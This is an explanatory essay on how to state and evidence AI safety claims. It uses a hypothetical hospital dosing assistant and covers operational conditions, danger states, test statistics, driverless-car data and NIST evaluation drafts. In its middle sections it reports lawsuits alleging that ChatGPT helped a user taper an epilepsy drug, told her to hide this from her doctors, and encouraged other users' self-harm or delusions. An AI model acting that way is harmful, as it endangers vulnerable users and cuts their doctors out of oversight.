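Khlaaf argues that this makes it intractable to evaluate the safety of such a model as a whole, because the hazards depend on the application and there are too many applications to examine. Aviation regulators similarly approve a particular design against specific requirements rather than certifying "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf therefore proposes extending the operational design domain from cars to AI in general. Its categories would be the application, the people involved, the ways harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and the organisation's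 assets. A company that used one model for several purposes would need a separate risk assessment for each.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, apply the argument to military AI. They see no reason to think that scores on puzzles and other generic tasks predict how a model will perform in target acquisition. In civilian use too, according to *Safe for Whom?* (2025), benchmark scores often fail to predict how models perform in real deployments, where safety depends on who the user is and what the user wants.

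Dobbe goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because safety is a property of the software, people and procedures together. Flying can be safe even though weather models make mistakes, because pilots get new measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes. A very accurate face recognition system can do serious harm if the wrong people use it. Dobbe thinks a simpler system that engineers can analyse is the more logical choice for many safety-critical uses.

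*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) calls for a pause in police use of general-purpose models until there are methods and findings for the specific police tasks involved. The New Lines Institute (2026) concludes that today's general-purpose models can't meet the standard for safety-critical uses, mainly because of problems with reliability, interpretability and human intervention. Better models could overturn the institute's conclusion, but they would not address Khlaaf's objection, because even a far more capable model has no defined conditions until someone decides where to use it.

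The argument is strong against "this model is safe" but weaker against more specific claims. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in a context of use, from "upstream" safety, which covers matters such as whether a model can evade human control or will explain how to make a bomb. An upstream claim can have a very wide C (every user and every request) because its set of danger states is narrow. One successful request for bomb instructions refutes it, whatever product the model is part of. But passing a test for bomb instructions is no evidence that the model can calculate a dose.

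To support downstream claims, developers can assess a model in a selection of scenarios. *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a post on the Alignment Forum, objects that nobody has specified what language models must do or where people can use them, so there is no standard for the models to fail. A reader agreed in a reply, but pointed out that developers can still consider requirements and unsuitable uses. This seems right, and it fits Khlaaf's proposal of one assessment per use. The results support a claim only about the scenarios the developers selected, so a hospital whose use is not among them has to do its own assessment.

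Usage policies instead rule out uses that nobody has assessed. They help if the developer enforces them, but a policy that customers routinely ignore doesn't change how the system is used. Ignoring a policy can also create legal duties for the customer. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives the example of an employee who uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen CVs although Microsoft's policy forbids it. The employer might then unknowingly count as the provider of a high-risk system, because under the AI Act anyone who changes a system's purpose in this way takes on a provider's duties.

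The most convincing reply is to divide the work between developer and deployer. The developer reports what it tested, which failures it knows of and which version it supplies. The company that builds or runs the product writes C and tests the product under it. Raman, Shen and colleagues similarly consider separate obligations for system providers and deployers in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, though their subject is fairness. NIST has begun drafting templates that could help with the developer's part. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the templates would make public documentation of models and datasets more consistent.

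The division has a weakness, which Dobbe describes as the distance between the people who program software and the people who know the setting where it will run. The hospital understands its patients but can't inspect the model, and the model's developer may never have heard of the hospital. A contract can reduce the problem if it fixes the model version, requires notice of changes and obliges the developer to pass on reports of failures. If the developer refuses, the hospital can't complete its list and has a good reason not to buy. NIST also suggests considering a "no-go" decision when the risks are too difficult to map.

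### The conditions for the dosing assistant

For the dosing assistant, the finished list might look like this:

| Item | Condition | How the hospital enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | propose a dose of a drug that a doctor has already chosen | the software offers no other function |
| Users | pharmacists who have completed the training | personal logins |
| Patients | inpatients aged 18 or over, not on dialysis | the software declines other records |
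| Drugs | those on the hospital's dated list | the software declines other drugs |
| Inputs | weight in kilograms; kidney function measured in the past four days | the software declines incomplete records |
| Surroundings | general wards, not intensive care | the software checks the ward code |
| Software and connected tools | one model version and one release of the records system | no updates without the committee's approval |
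| Human check | a pharmacist checks every dose; the claim also counts approvals given without reading | staffing for one minute per dose, and spot checks |
| Period | 12 months, or until another item changes | a review date |

Software can check most of the conditions. The human check is the weakest, because a login shows who approved a dose but not whether that person read the proposal. The hospital can use spot checks to estimate how often pharmacists read the proposals, for instance by inserting deliberately wrong test proposals, making sure none can reach a ward, and counting how many the pharmacists catch.

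A list like this can be too vague. Suppose the vendor had written only "for use by qualified staff in suitable clinical settings". After an overdose, the hospital and the vendor would disagree about whether the ward was suitable, and the wording would not settle the dispute. Testers would also not know which patients to include. *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* warns that nobody can be confident in a claim of safe operation if the description of the context is too sparse, but that a description with every conceivable detail becomes unmanageable. A simple test is to have two pharmacists each sort the same 100 past cases into those inside and those outside the conditions. If they disagree about many cases, the wording needs revising.

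A list of conditions can also be so narrow that ordinary use falls outside it. Suppose the committee had required a kidney test from the past 48 hours, and the hospital tests stable patients every Monday and Thursday. Those patients would fall outside the conditions for three days of every week. Staff would soon ask for a way to override the assistant's refusals, and the safety claim would no longer describe what happens on the wards. The four-day rule avoids this, but the vendor has to show that the assistant is safe for patients whose kidney function has changed since the test.

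Small restrictions also add up. If a list has seven independent conditions and each is true of 95 per cent of proposals, all seven hold for only about 70 per cent. Carmakers face the same pressure to widen their conditions. According to Fraunhofer's *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, vehicles will need to support larger domains on the way to full autonomy.

Before signing, the hospital can count how many of last month's 60,000 doses the draft list covers. If the list covers too few, the vendor can test the assistant on more kinds of patients and expand the list, or the hospital can hire enough staff to calculate the remaining doses by hand.

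## Deciding which harms count as danger

The hospital has a risk limit for its dosing assistant and a list of conditions, but it has not yet written down D, the set of danger states. Until it does, one reviewer could record a wrong order as a failure while another records nothing for the same order because the patient was fine. The definition's wording from "lead to" onwards determines how to classify some of these cases, and whoever makes the claim decides the rest.

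### Danger comes before harm

Something can be endangered without being harmed, and Guide 51 defines the stages from exposure to harm. In a *hazardous situation*, people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. A *hazardous event* is one that can cause harm. *Harm* is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The previous edition used "harmful event" instead of "hazardous event", but the new term is better because such an event may not hurt anyone.

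TS 5723 does not specify the stage at which danger begins, and the choice greatly affects what the hospital counts. Suppose, as before, that the software proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 times, and that pharmacists approve one proposal in 100 without reading it and miss one in 200 of the dangerous doses they read. Suppose also that nurses stop half of the dangerous orders that reach them, and that one in ten of the remaining doses injures the patient.

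| What the hospital counts | How many it can expect |
|---|---|
| Dangerous proposals by the software | 73 a year |
| Dangerous orders approved by a pharmacist | about 1 a year |
| Dangerous doses given to a patient | about 1 every 2 years |
| Injured patients | about 1 every 18 years |

If the hospital counted only injuries, it might wait 18 years for the first one, and by then the vendor would have replaced the software many times. Dangerous proposals are much more common, but most are errors that the pharmacist's check is meant to catch.

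A reasonable threshold is the last check on the list of conditions. Once an error has passed that check, only luck or an unplanned intervention can protect the patient. For the dosing assistant, the last check is the pharmacist's approval of the order. If a nurse then happens to notice the error, the near miss still counts as a failure. The hospital could move the threshold to the bedside by having nurses recheck every dose, but it would have to add that check to the conditions and measure how well it works.

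The error also has to be large enough to endanger someone. A dose two per cent above the ideal can pass every check and harm nobody. In Guide 51, being safe means being protected from recognised hazards that are "likely to cause harm", which suggests that the reviewer could ask whether a doctor who saw the order would have to step in to prevent an injury.

Counting near misses makes wards that report them conscientiously seem more dangerous than wards that don't, so managers may discourage reporting. The hospital can avoid this by reviewing a random sample of approved orders.

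A dangerous "state" can also build up slowly. For example, the antibiotic gentamicin can damage the kidneys. If each day's dose were slightly too high, no single order would alarm a doctor, but after a week the patient could be in danger. Each run of the dosing assistant covers a single dose, so a reviewer who looks at runs one at a time would miss this. The hospital should therefore review whole courses of treatment as well. Guide 51 can similarly apply to long-term effects on health.

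### Harm through other people's actions

The dosing assistant proposes doses, and a person decides whether to give them. On a narrow reading of "lead to", a system leads to danger only if no human decision comes between what the system does and the danger. An infusion pump that runs too fast would lead to danger in this sense, but the dosing assistant would not, however bad its proposals were. On a broad reading, a system also leads to danger when people predictably cause it by acting on the system's output.

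The narrow reading has some appeal. Pharmacists are professionals who make their own decisions, and if software were unsafe whenever somebody did something harmful with it, every search engine and word processor would be unsafe.

However, the narrow reading would make every system that only gives advice safe by definition, and NIST can't have meant that. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) includes recommendations among the outputs of AI systems, and traces some risks to how people use a system and who operates it. It also suggests that systems whose outputs have a "direct or indirect impact on humans" may need higher priority at first. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit, defining a "serious incident" as one in which a system "directly or indirectly leads to" a death or another listed harm.

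It is harder to decide how far the broad reading extends. A user might ask a chatbot how to make a poison, get accurate instructions and poison a relative. Unlike the pharmacist, who wanted to help the patient and didn't know the dose was wrong, the poisoner understood the instructions and meant to kill. Most people would put most of the blame on the poisoner, but "lead to" is about causes, and a danger can have several, just as bad brakes and a speeding driver can both lead to the same crash.

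A reviewer can apply the same test to both cases by asking whether the output made the danger much more likely and whether the developer could have predicted that someone would act on it. The wrong dose clearly meets the test. The poison instructions meet it if the user couldn't easily have found them elsewhere, since a developer with millions of users can predict that a few will want to hurt somebody.

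A developer can use the defined conditions to exclude deliberate misuse openly, as with sabotage in the hospital, instead of relying on a narrow reading of "lead to". That exclusion is much less convincing for a chatbot that anyone can use.

A recent lawsuit shows why the choice of reading matters. Bowen Wan, a software engineer with severe epilepsy, died in February 2026 after tapering off lamotrigine, an anti-seizure drug. According to The Straits Times' *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT helped her cut the dose from 400 milligrams a day towards zero and reassured her about warning signs. Her parents sued OpenAI in October. They allege that ChatGPT designed the tapering schedule and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

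ChatGPT did not lead to the danger on the narrow reading, because Wan decided for herself what to take, but it did on the broad reading if the allegations are true. The suit also alleges that the chatbot advised her to hide the change from her doctors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Sued By Parents Of Amazon Engineer With Epilepsy Who Died*. That would strengthen the case for the broad reading, because her doctors were the people most likely to stop the taper.

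EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) points out that no court has tested the claim that the taper contributed to Wan's death. The claim may be hard to prove, since people with severe epilepsy can die suddenly even while taking their medication. A safety reviewer can more easily judge whether the taper put her in danger. Doctors told the newspaper that it was unsafe and could trigger seizures. If they are right, Wan was in danger as soon as she followed it, whatever caused her death.

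### Whether "health" includes mental health

Several other suits against OpenAI concern users' mental health. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, has announced a suit over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a man with bipolar disorder alleges ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

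*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed four more private suits the same day, after a dozen earlier ones, many of which are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California. Florida had already sued in June, so nine state courts are set to consider many of the same claims in parallel. The complaints contain allegations rather than findings.

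The phrase "human life" covers the deaths and any suicide attempt that the person survives, so the dispute in those cases is about whether the system did "lead to" the danger. Whether "health" includes mental health matters only for psychological harm that doesn't put a life at risk, such as delusions, depression or a growing dependence on a chatbot.

Two main arguments support leaving psychological harm out. The first is that NIST's second draft mentioned it and the final text does not, so NIST might have removed it deliberately. The second is that distress is an ordinary part of life. A system that marks exams correctly will still upset the students who fail, and it would be odd to call it unsafe for that reason.

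The arguments for including psychological harm seem stronger. Hospitals treat depression and psychosis as illnesses, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines harm without the word "physical". Microsoft's table for assessing harms lists emotional or psychological distress under "risk of injury", next to physical damage. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, puts physical and psychological health in a single category.

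The problem of the disappointed students is one of severity, and it arises with physical harm too. A chair can bruise a shin, but people don't call it unsafe for that reason. A reviewer could count an illness that a doctor would treat, or a serious worsening of one, and ignore ordinary distress. A developer also can't assume that its users are healthy. Guide 51 tells drafters of standards to consider vulnerable consumers, including people at greater risk because of a mental condition.

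Psychological danger is likely to be harder to detect than a wrong dose, because it can develop over thousands of messages. Wan averaged more than 1,500 messages a week in 2025. A test that scores one reply at a time could pass every reply and miss that a user was gradually losing touch with reality. For a companion chatbot, which people use for friendship or emotional support, each test run should cover months of conversation with the same user.

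The lawsuits can't show how common such harm is. One well-documented case would refute the strict claim, but estimating a rate requires knowing how many people used the chatbot in a similar way and how many of them would have become ill anyway. The best evidence would come from randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or not and having clinicians assess both groups over several months. Such a trial could measure common problems like depression, but it would need a very large sample to detect an effect on suicide.

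### Harms outside the list

Other bodies have chosen a different list from the four protected things in TS 5723. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) has an almost identical definition in its glossary of process safety, but its list is "human life, economics or environment". That would cover a factory accident that ruined a town's economy without damaging anyone's property, which TS 5723 would not. A slow poisoning that made people ill without killing them would clearly count under TS 5723, but the AIChE list doesn't mention health.

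Many serious harms from AI are on neither list. For example, Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) describes a hiring tool that automatically rejects candidates because of their birth year. They lose a chance to earn a living, but their lives, health and property are not in danger in any ordinary sense. NIST puts some of these harms under other characteristics of a trustworthy system, and some of them can also become a danger to health or life:

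| Harm | Its own characteristic in the AI RMF | How it could also become a danger |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | "fair – with harmful bias managed" | sick patients from one group get less care |
| Loss of privacy | "privacy-enhanced" | a leaked address helps a violent ex-partner |
| Loss of livelihood | none | a worker loses health insurance along with the job |
| Damage to institutions | none | people stop trusting accurate warnings about an epidemic |

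Other violations of rights, such as a wrongful arrest, have no characteristic of their own either. They still count as risks under the AI RMF, which covers threats to civil liberties and rights as well as harm to groups, organisations and society. The US State Department's *Risk Management Profile for AI and Human Rights* (2025) applies the framework to such harms.

The stated purpose of the EU's AI Act includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights together, whereas NIST treats safety and rights separately. The Act's definition of a serious incident also includes breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The hiring tool could therefore be a high-risk system under the Act even though it would pass the test in TS 5723.

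A narrow meaning of "safe" has practical advantages. If "unsafe" could refer to an overdose, a biased shortlist or a data leak, a buyer told that a system was unsafe would not know what was wrong or which expert to call. Separate terms also make trade-offs visible. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that make a system less accurate when data is scarce. In a hospital, that could mean protecting patients' records but getting worse doses. The committee should make that choice openly, and a single verdict of "safe" would hide it.

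The main objection to the narrow sense of "safe" is that most people don't understand the word that way. The chief accusation in the state suits against OpenAI is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the harms alleged in the complaints include encouraging suicide, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking and the collection of children's data. If a company calls its system "safe" and means only that it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment, its customers, and perhaps a court, may take the word to cover much more.

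The narrow meaning can also lead to neglect of other harms, because a company might conclude that they can wait if NIST puts risks of serious injury or death first. In its comments on the second draft, the American Civil Liberties Union considered systems that directly affect people's livelihood, liberty or family to be inherently high-risk. ACLU (2022) also described a case in which discrimination itself threatened health. Some US hospitals used an algorithm that predicted patients' costs and treated the prediction as a measure of how sick they were. Black patients had less money and less access to care, so they had cost less than white patients with the same needs. The algorithm therefore rated them as less sick, and they may have missed out on extra care.

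The narrow definition of safety already covers this case, because going without necessary care endangers a patient's health. But a reviewer who classified it as a "fairness" problem and looked only for overdoses would have missed the danger. The narrow definition is still better for a technical claim, provided that the claim names the harms it covers and the reviewer checks whether any other harms could lead to injury or illness. A company that advertises its product to the public should say what it tested for rather than just call the product "safe".

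### The danger states of the dosing assistant

For the dosing assistant, the committee could define three danger states:

| Danger state | When it begins | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose | a pharmacist approves a dose high enough to injure this patient, given age, weight and kidney function | a high dose that a doctor chose deliberately and is monitoring |
| Missed interaction | a pharmacist approves a dose that is dangerous in combination with the patient's other drugs | a known interaction that the ward already manages with blood tests |
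| Delayed treatment | the patient has gone without an effective dose for longer than the limit for that drug | a delay because the pharmacy has run out of the drug |

An underdose belongs in the same category as delayed treatment, since a patient who gets less than half the correct dose may be little better off than one who gets nothing. The time limit for a delay has to depend on the drug. An hour may be too long for a patient with sepsis to wait for an antibiotic, but a vitamin can usually wait until the next day.

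Listing the missed interactions shows that the conditions are incomplete. Fluconazole, a common antifungal drug, slows the breakdown of the blood thinner warfarin, so a normal dose of warfarin can cause bleeding in a patient who takes both. The hospital's list of inputs includes only weight and kidney function, so the assistant can't detect that a patient takes fluconazole. The committee can either add the patient's current drugs to the required inputs or make the pharmacist responsible for interactions and allow more than one minute per check.

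Delayed treatment is the easiest danger to overlook, because nobody does anything visibly wrong. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a case outside hospitals, in which a pastor alleges that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. In the hospital, the most likely cause of delay is the assistant's caution. When a record is incomplete, it declines to propose a dose, and someone has to work it out by hand. If it declines 100 of 2,000 requests a day and each takes ten minutes, the hospital needs nearly 17 extra hours of staff time every day.

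The claim as it stands doesn't cover this danger, because it refers to "an order that endangers the patient" and a delay may involve no order at all. A better version is:

*Under the written conditions, the probability that a request to the assistant ends in an overdose, a missed interaction or a delayed treatment, as defined by the committee, is at most 1 in 1,000,000.*

This claim is much harder to meet. If only one refusal in 1,000 leads to a dangerous delay, the hospital will have one such delay every ten days. That is one in 20,000 requests, or 50 times the limit, even if the assistant never proposes a wrong dose. The committee could set a separate, higher limit for delays, but it would first have to compare them with the delays patients faced before the hospital bought the assistant. It could also keep enough pharmacists on duty to handle the refusals, starting with the drugs that can't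 wait.

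## Gathering evidence that the system is safe within its conditions

The hospital now has a claim about its dosing assistant, with written conditions, three danger states and a limit of one in a million, but no evidence for it. Under TS 5723, a trustworthy system meets expectations in a verifiable way, so an outsider must be able to check the evidence. Delayed treatment is the easiest of the three dangers to measure, because the software can log how long each patient waits after a refusal. Dangerous orders are much rarer, and most of the work of gathering evidence goes into them.

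### What NIST asks for

Under Measure 2.6, a system "is demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, even though some risk remains. NIST also calls for the organisation to evaluate the system regularly for the safety risks it identified under Map. The ability to fail safely matters most when someone uses the system beyond the limits of its knowledge. The safety metrics should reflect reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the time it takes to respond to failures.

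Two neighbouring outcomes concern the quality of the evidence. Under Measure 2.3, a team demonstrates the system's performance in conditions similar to deployment. Under Measure 2.5, the team documents how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which the developers built the system.

*Measure*, a chapter of NIST's Playbook, suggests that teams use test data and simulations before they test a system in live operation. It also suggests putting the system under stress, for example with a heavy load, and recreating the conditions of past incidents and near misses. Another method it suggests is chaos engineering, in which testers deliberately break parts of a system to see how the rest responds. At the hospital, testers could bring back the old records with weights in pounds, send a whole morning's requests in ten minutes, or disconnect the records system halfway through a request.

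NIST doesn't specify a number of test cases or a level of confidence. The Playbook mentions "exhaustive testing", but a dosing assistant has too many possible inputs for that. Eighty ages, 100 weights, 100 levels of kidney function and 300 drugs alone make 240 million combinations. If the assistant uses a large model, mathematical proof isn't a realistic alternative either. In its *Outline* (2025) for a standard on AI testing, NIST considers formal verification of large models generally unachievable and expects evaluators to rely often on probabilistic findings. The hospital therefore has to test a sample of cases and work out what the results show about the rest.

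### What a clean test shows

Suppose the vendor picks n cases at random, runs the assistant on each, and finds no dangerous dose. If the true rate of dangerous doses is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A system with a failure rate above the bound would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of failing at least once during the test.

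After 3,000 cases with no dangerous dose, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous doses is one in 1,000. At 2,000 proposals a day, there could still be up to two dangerous proposals every day. If pharmacists independently catch 95 per cent of them, a dangerous order could still get through about one day in ten. That is one in 20,000 proposals, or 50 times the committee's limit.

The assistant may be much better than the bound, but the test can't establish that. The test is also not very good at finding faults, because an assistant that proposed a dangerous dose once in 10,000 cases would get through 3,000 cases without an error about 74 per cent of the time.

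The number of clean cases the vendor needs depends heavily on the pharmacists:

| Dangerous proposals that pharmacists catch | Highest rate the software may have | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 95 per cent | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| 98.5 per cent | 1 in 15,000 | 45,000 |
| 99.5 per cent | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |

The third row matches the earlier example, in which pharmacists approve some proposals unread. Checking 45,000 test cases by hand at one minute each would take 750 hours, which is expensive, but a vendor with several customers could afford it.

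The hospital also has to measure how often the pharmacists miss wrong proposals, and that estimate is uncertain too. Suppose it plants 400 wrong proposals and the pharmacists miss six, or 1.5 per cent. The upper bound after six misses is about 11.8/400, so the true miss rate could be nearly 3 per cent. To allow for that, the vendor would need almost 90,000 clean cases instead of 45,000.

The hospital would learn too slowly if it just switched the assistant on and watched. After a full year, or 730,000 requests, without a dangerous order, it could only bound the rate of dangerous orders at about one in 243,000 requests. Confirming the limit this way would take more than four years, but the claim lasts for only 12 months. The problem is much worse for rarer and larger disasters.

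If the vendor finds one dangerous dose among its 3,000 cases, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or one in 630. If the vendor repairs the fault and reruns the same cases without finding another dangerous dose, that is evidence that the repair worked. But the vendor has adjusted the software to those cases, so it needs new ones before it can use the 3/n rule again.

### Assumptions behind the arithmetic

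The most important assumption is that the test cases resemble the real ones. If the vendor takes 3,000 cases from a textbook, or from a hospital with much younger patients, the bound applies only to cases like those. The best source is a random sample of the hospital's own recent records, limited to those that meet the written conditions.

Even a good random sample contains few patients from small groups. Suppose one inpatient in 100 weighs less than 45 kilograms. A sample of 3,000 then includes about 30 such patients, and if all 30 cases are clean, the bound is one in ten. The hospital could add more of these patients, but at 20 requests a day from this group, collecting 45,000 would take over six years. The committee can instead pool records with other hospitals, accept weaker evidence for these patients, or leave them out of the conditions.

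The cases also have to be independent. Ten days of requests for each of 300 patients make 3,000 cases, but if the assistant makes an error with a patient's record on Monday, it will probably make one on Tuesday as well. The 3,000 cases therefore provide closer to the amount of evidence that 300 independent cases would than 3,000.

It is harder to make the pharmacists' checks independent of the software. If a nurse has typed the wrong weight into the record, both the assistant and the pharmacist who checks its result will calculate from that weight. Pharmacists might catch 98.5 per cent of planted arithmetic errors but almost none of the errors that come from a wrong record. The planted errors should therefore include some caused by wrong data in the record.

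Someone also has to decide which test doses were dangerous. If the reviewers recognise only half of the dangerous doses, the bound doubles to 6/n. The software also has to be the same version in the test and on the ward, and behave the same way in both places, which recent models do not always do.

### Evidence from driverless cars

Companies have tested driverless cars for many years. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculates how much test driving would show that the cars' death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could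 not establish safety by test driving alone before they let the public ride.

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is close to the RAND figure, but that figure applies only if there have been no deaths, whoever is at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Counting that death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

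Researchers therefore mostly compare outcomes that happen more often. The peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, with a 95 per cent interval from 87 to 99 per cent. For crashes with a suspected serious injury or a death, the reduction was 85 per cent, but the interval was wider, from 39 to 99 per cent, because there were so few of these crashes.

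The company's later figures narrow this down. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 55 crashes. That works out at about three crashes, compared with 58 in the human benchmark. Even if the benchmark is exact, a count as small as three leaves the reduction uncertain, at between roughly 85 and 99 per cent.

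Researchers outside Waymo have also found reductions. For *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each crash in reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers over about 50 million miles. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance data covering 25.3 million miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for drivers in general.

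Injury counts can make driverless cars look safer than they are, because an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes reported to the US government by all operators and found that 52 per cent of the driverless cars involved had no passenger. A smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes caused injuries, and empty cars explained about 42 per cent of that gap. Jang also warns against using towed cars as a sign of severity, because operators tow a car whenever it can't go on driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

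Together, these findings are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in the cities where they operate. They are weaker evidence for any one version of the software, because Waymo kept changing it while the miles accumulated. If every version counts as a new system, each has driven far fewer than 271 million miles. A hospital that updates its assistant every few months would have the same problem.

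A system with a good average safety record can also fail in a specific situation. In December 2025 Waymo announced a software recall because its cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported 19 such cases since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had already tried to fix the problem. Nobody was hurt. In announcing the recall, Waymo pointed out that its cars had far fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers.

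A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in crash statistics, however many miles they cover. The school district found the problem because it was looking at buses. Passing the bus still counts as unsafe under TS 5723, because children crossing the road were in danger, or would have been if they had stepped out. A school bus on a weekday morning is also ordinary traffic, well within the conditions for which Waymo designed its cars.

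One remedy is to test each important manoeuvre separately instead of relying on an average. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. It demonstrated only six of the 14 driving competencies tested and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe situations. The hospital could similarly list the assistant's main tasks, such as a first dose, a change after a kidney test and a switch from a drip to tablets, and require a pass on each. Such a list only helps if it includes situations that are easy to overlook, such as the school buses.

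### Asking a language model more than once

If the dosing assistant runs on a language model, it may answer correctly once and incorrectly the next time, even for the same patient. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inconsistency in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions in families of four close variants and had 18 models answer them repeatedly. The questions are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

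The five best models gave the right answer 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and the variants, the average for these five fell to 86 per cent, and the weakest scored 80.5 per cent. All five could solve every family at least some of the time, so the lower scores reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong, so a hospital can't conclude from these percentages that an assistant built on one of these models will get two to four doses in 100 wrong in ordinary work. But the result is a good reason to run each test case several times, because a single run will usually miss a dangerous dose that the assistant gives in one run out of ten. It is also a good reason to change details that shouldn't affect the dose,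 such as the order in which the record lists the patient's drugs.

Repeated runs on one record reveal inconsistent answers, but ten such runs don't count as ten independent cases in the 3/n rule. Testers need new records to cover situations that nobody has tested.

The type of input also matters. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual input than with text. An assistant that read doses from scanned charts would need separate tests of that ability. The hospital avoids the need for these tests by letting the assistant read only fixed fields.

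### Deciding what to test

With this many possible tests, a team needs a way to choose. In August 2026 NIST released a draft method, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments until 6 October. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Verification checks that a product meets its specification, and validation checks that it meets the needs of its intended use. The vendor can verify the product alone, but validation requires someone who knows the wards.

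The draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives its four stages, which might look like this for the dosing assistant:

1. *Articulate and organise.* The committee writes down what it needs to know, for example how often a dangerous proposal gets past a pharmacist on a night shift.
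2. *Define and construct.* It chooses the measures and builds the tests, such as planted errors at three in the morning.
3. *Apply and measure.* The testers run them and record the results.
4. *Synthesise and interrogate.* The committee works out what the results support, and what nobody tested.

According to Marks, NIST also warns in the draft of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it can stop being a good measure. A vendor that knows the hospital's test cases can tune the assistant to pass them without making it safer in other cases. The hospital should therefore keep its cases secret and replace them from time to time. Standard benchmarks are even more vulnerable because vendors can practise on them for months. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announces another 2026 draft, says that such tests can't meet every evaluation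 objective.

### Safety cases

By now the hospital has test results, planted errors, login records and logs of delays. A *safety case* explains how this evidence supports the claim that the system is safe within its conditions. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), standard 15026-1, uses the broader term "assurance case" for a document that an outsider can audit and that uses evidence to argue convincingly and soundly for a claim in a given context. The 1998 standard in which the sentence on safety first appeared was also numbered 15026.

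In this standard, a claim is a true-or-false statement that a property stays within certain limits for a certain time under stated conditions. It also limits the uncertainty about whether the property does so. The committee's claim has a limit of one in a million, a period of 12 months and a page of conditions, but it doesn't include how sure the hospital has to be. The committee should add a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, before anyone starts testing.

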